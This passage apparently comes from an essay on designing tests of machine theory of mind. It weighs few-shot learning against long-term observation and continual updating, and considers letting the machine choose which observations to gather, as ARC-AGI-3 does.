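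*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, includes a reply to Chollet. One speaker doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that doing so is one sign of intelligence. Similarly, learning about people quickly is one sign of understanding them, but not all there is to it. System B learns slowly, yet after 50 observations it has learned more about people than A ever does, and it would be odd to say that it understands them less because it took longer.

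Close friends know things about a woman that nobody could infer from general knowledge, such as why she never talks about her brother, and they notice when she changes. Cuzzolin's first principle for a machine theory of mind is continual updating. He also points to DynToM, which tests understanding of characters' mental states across connected scenes, because most tests don't measure how these states develop over time. Few-shot tests should therefore supplement tests that use long records, including records of people who change.

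Friends also ask questions, but the machine in a typical few-shot test only gets the observations it is given. *ARC-AGI-3* treats exploration as a separate ability because getting information in the real world usually takes effort. For example, an observer who can't tell whether somebody likes the bear or dislikes the ball could put a third toy on the table. A few-shot test could let the machine choose what to ask or which situation to see next, and count how many observations it needs, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts actions.

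Letting observers ask their own questions would make it harder to keep the evidence equal, since each would collect different observations. People also choose what to tell each observer. Somebody who has just lost a job might tell an old friend the truth but tell a stranger that everything is fine, even if both ask the same question.
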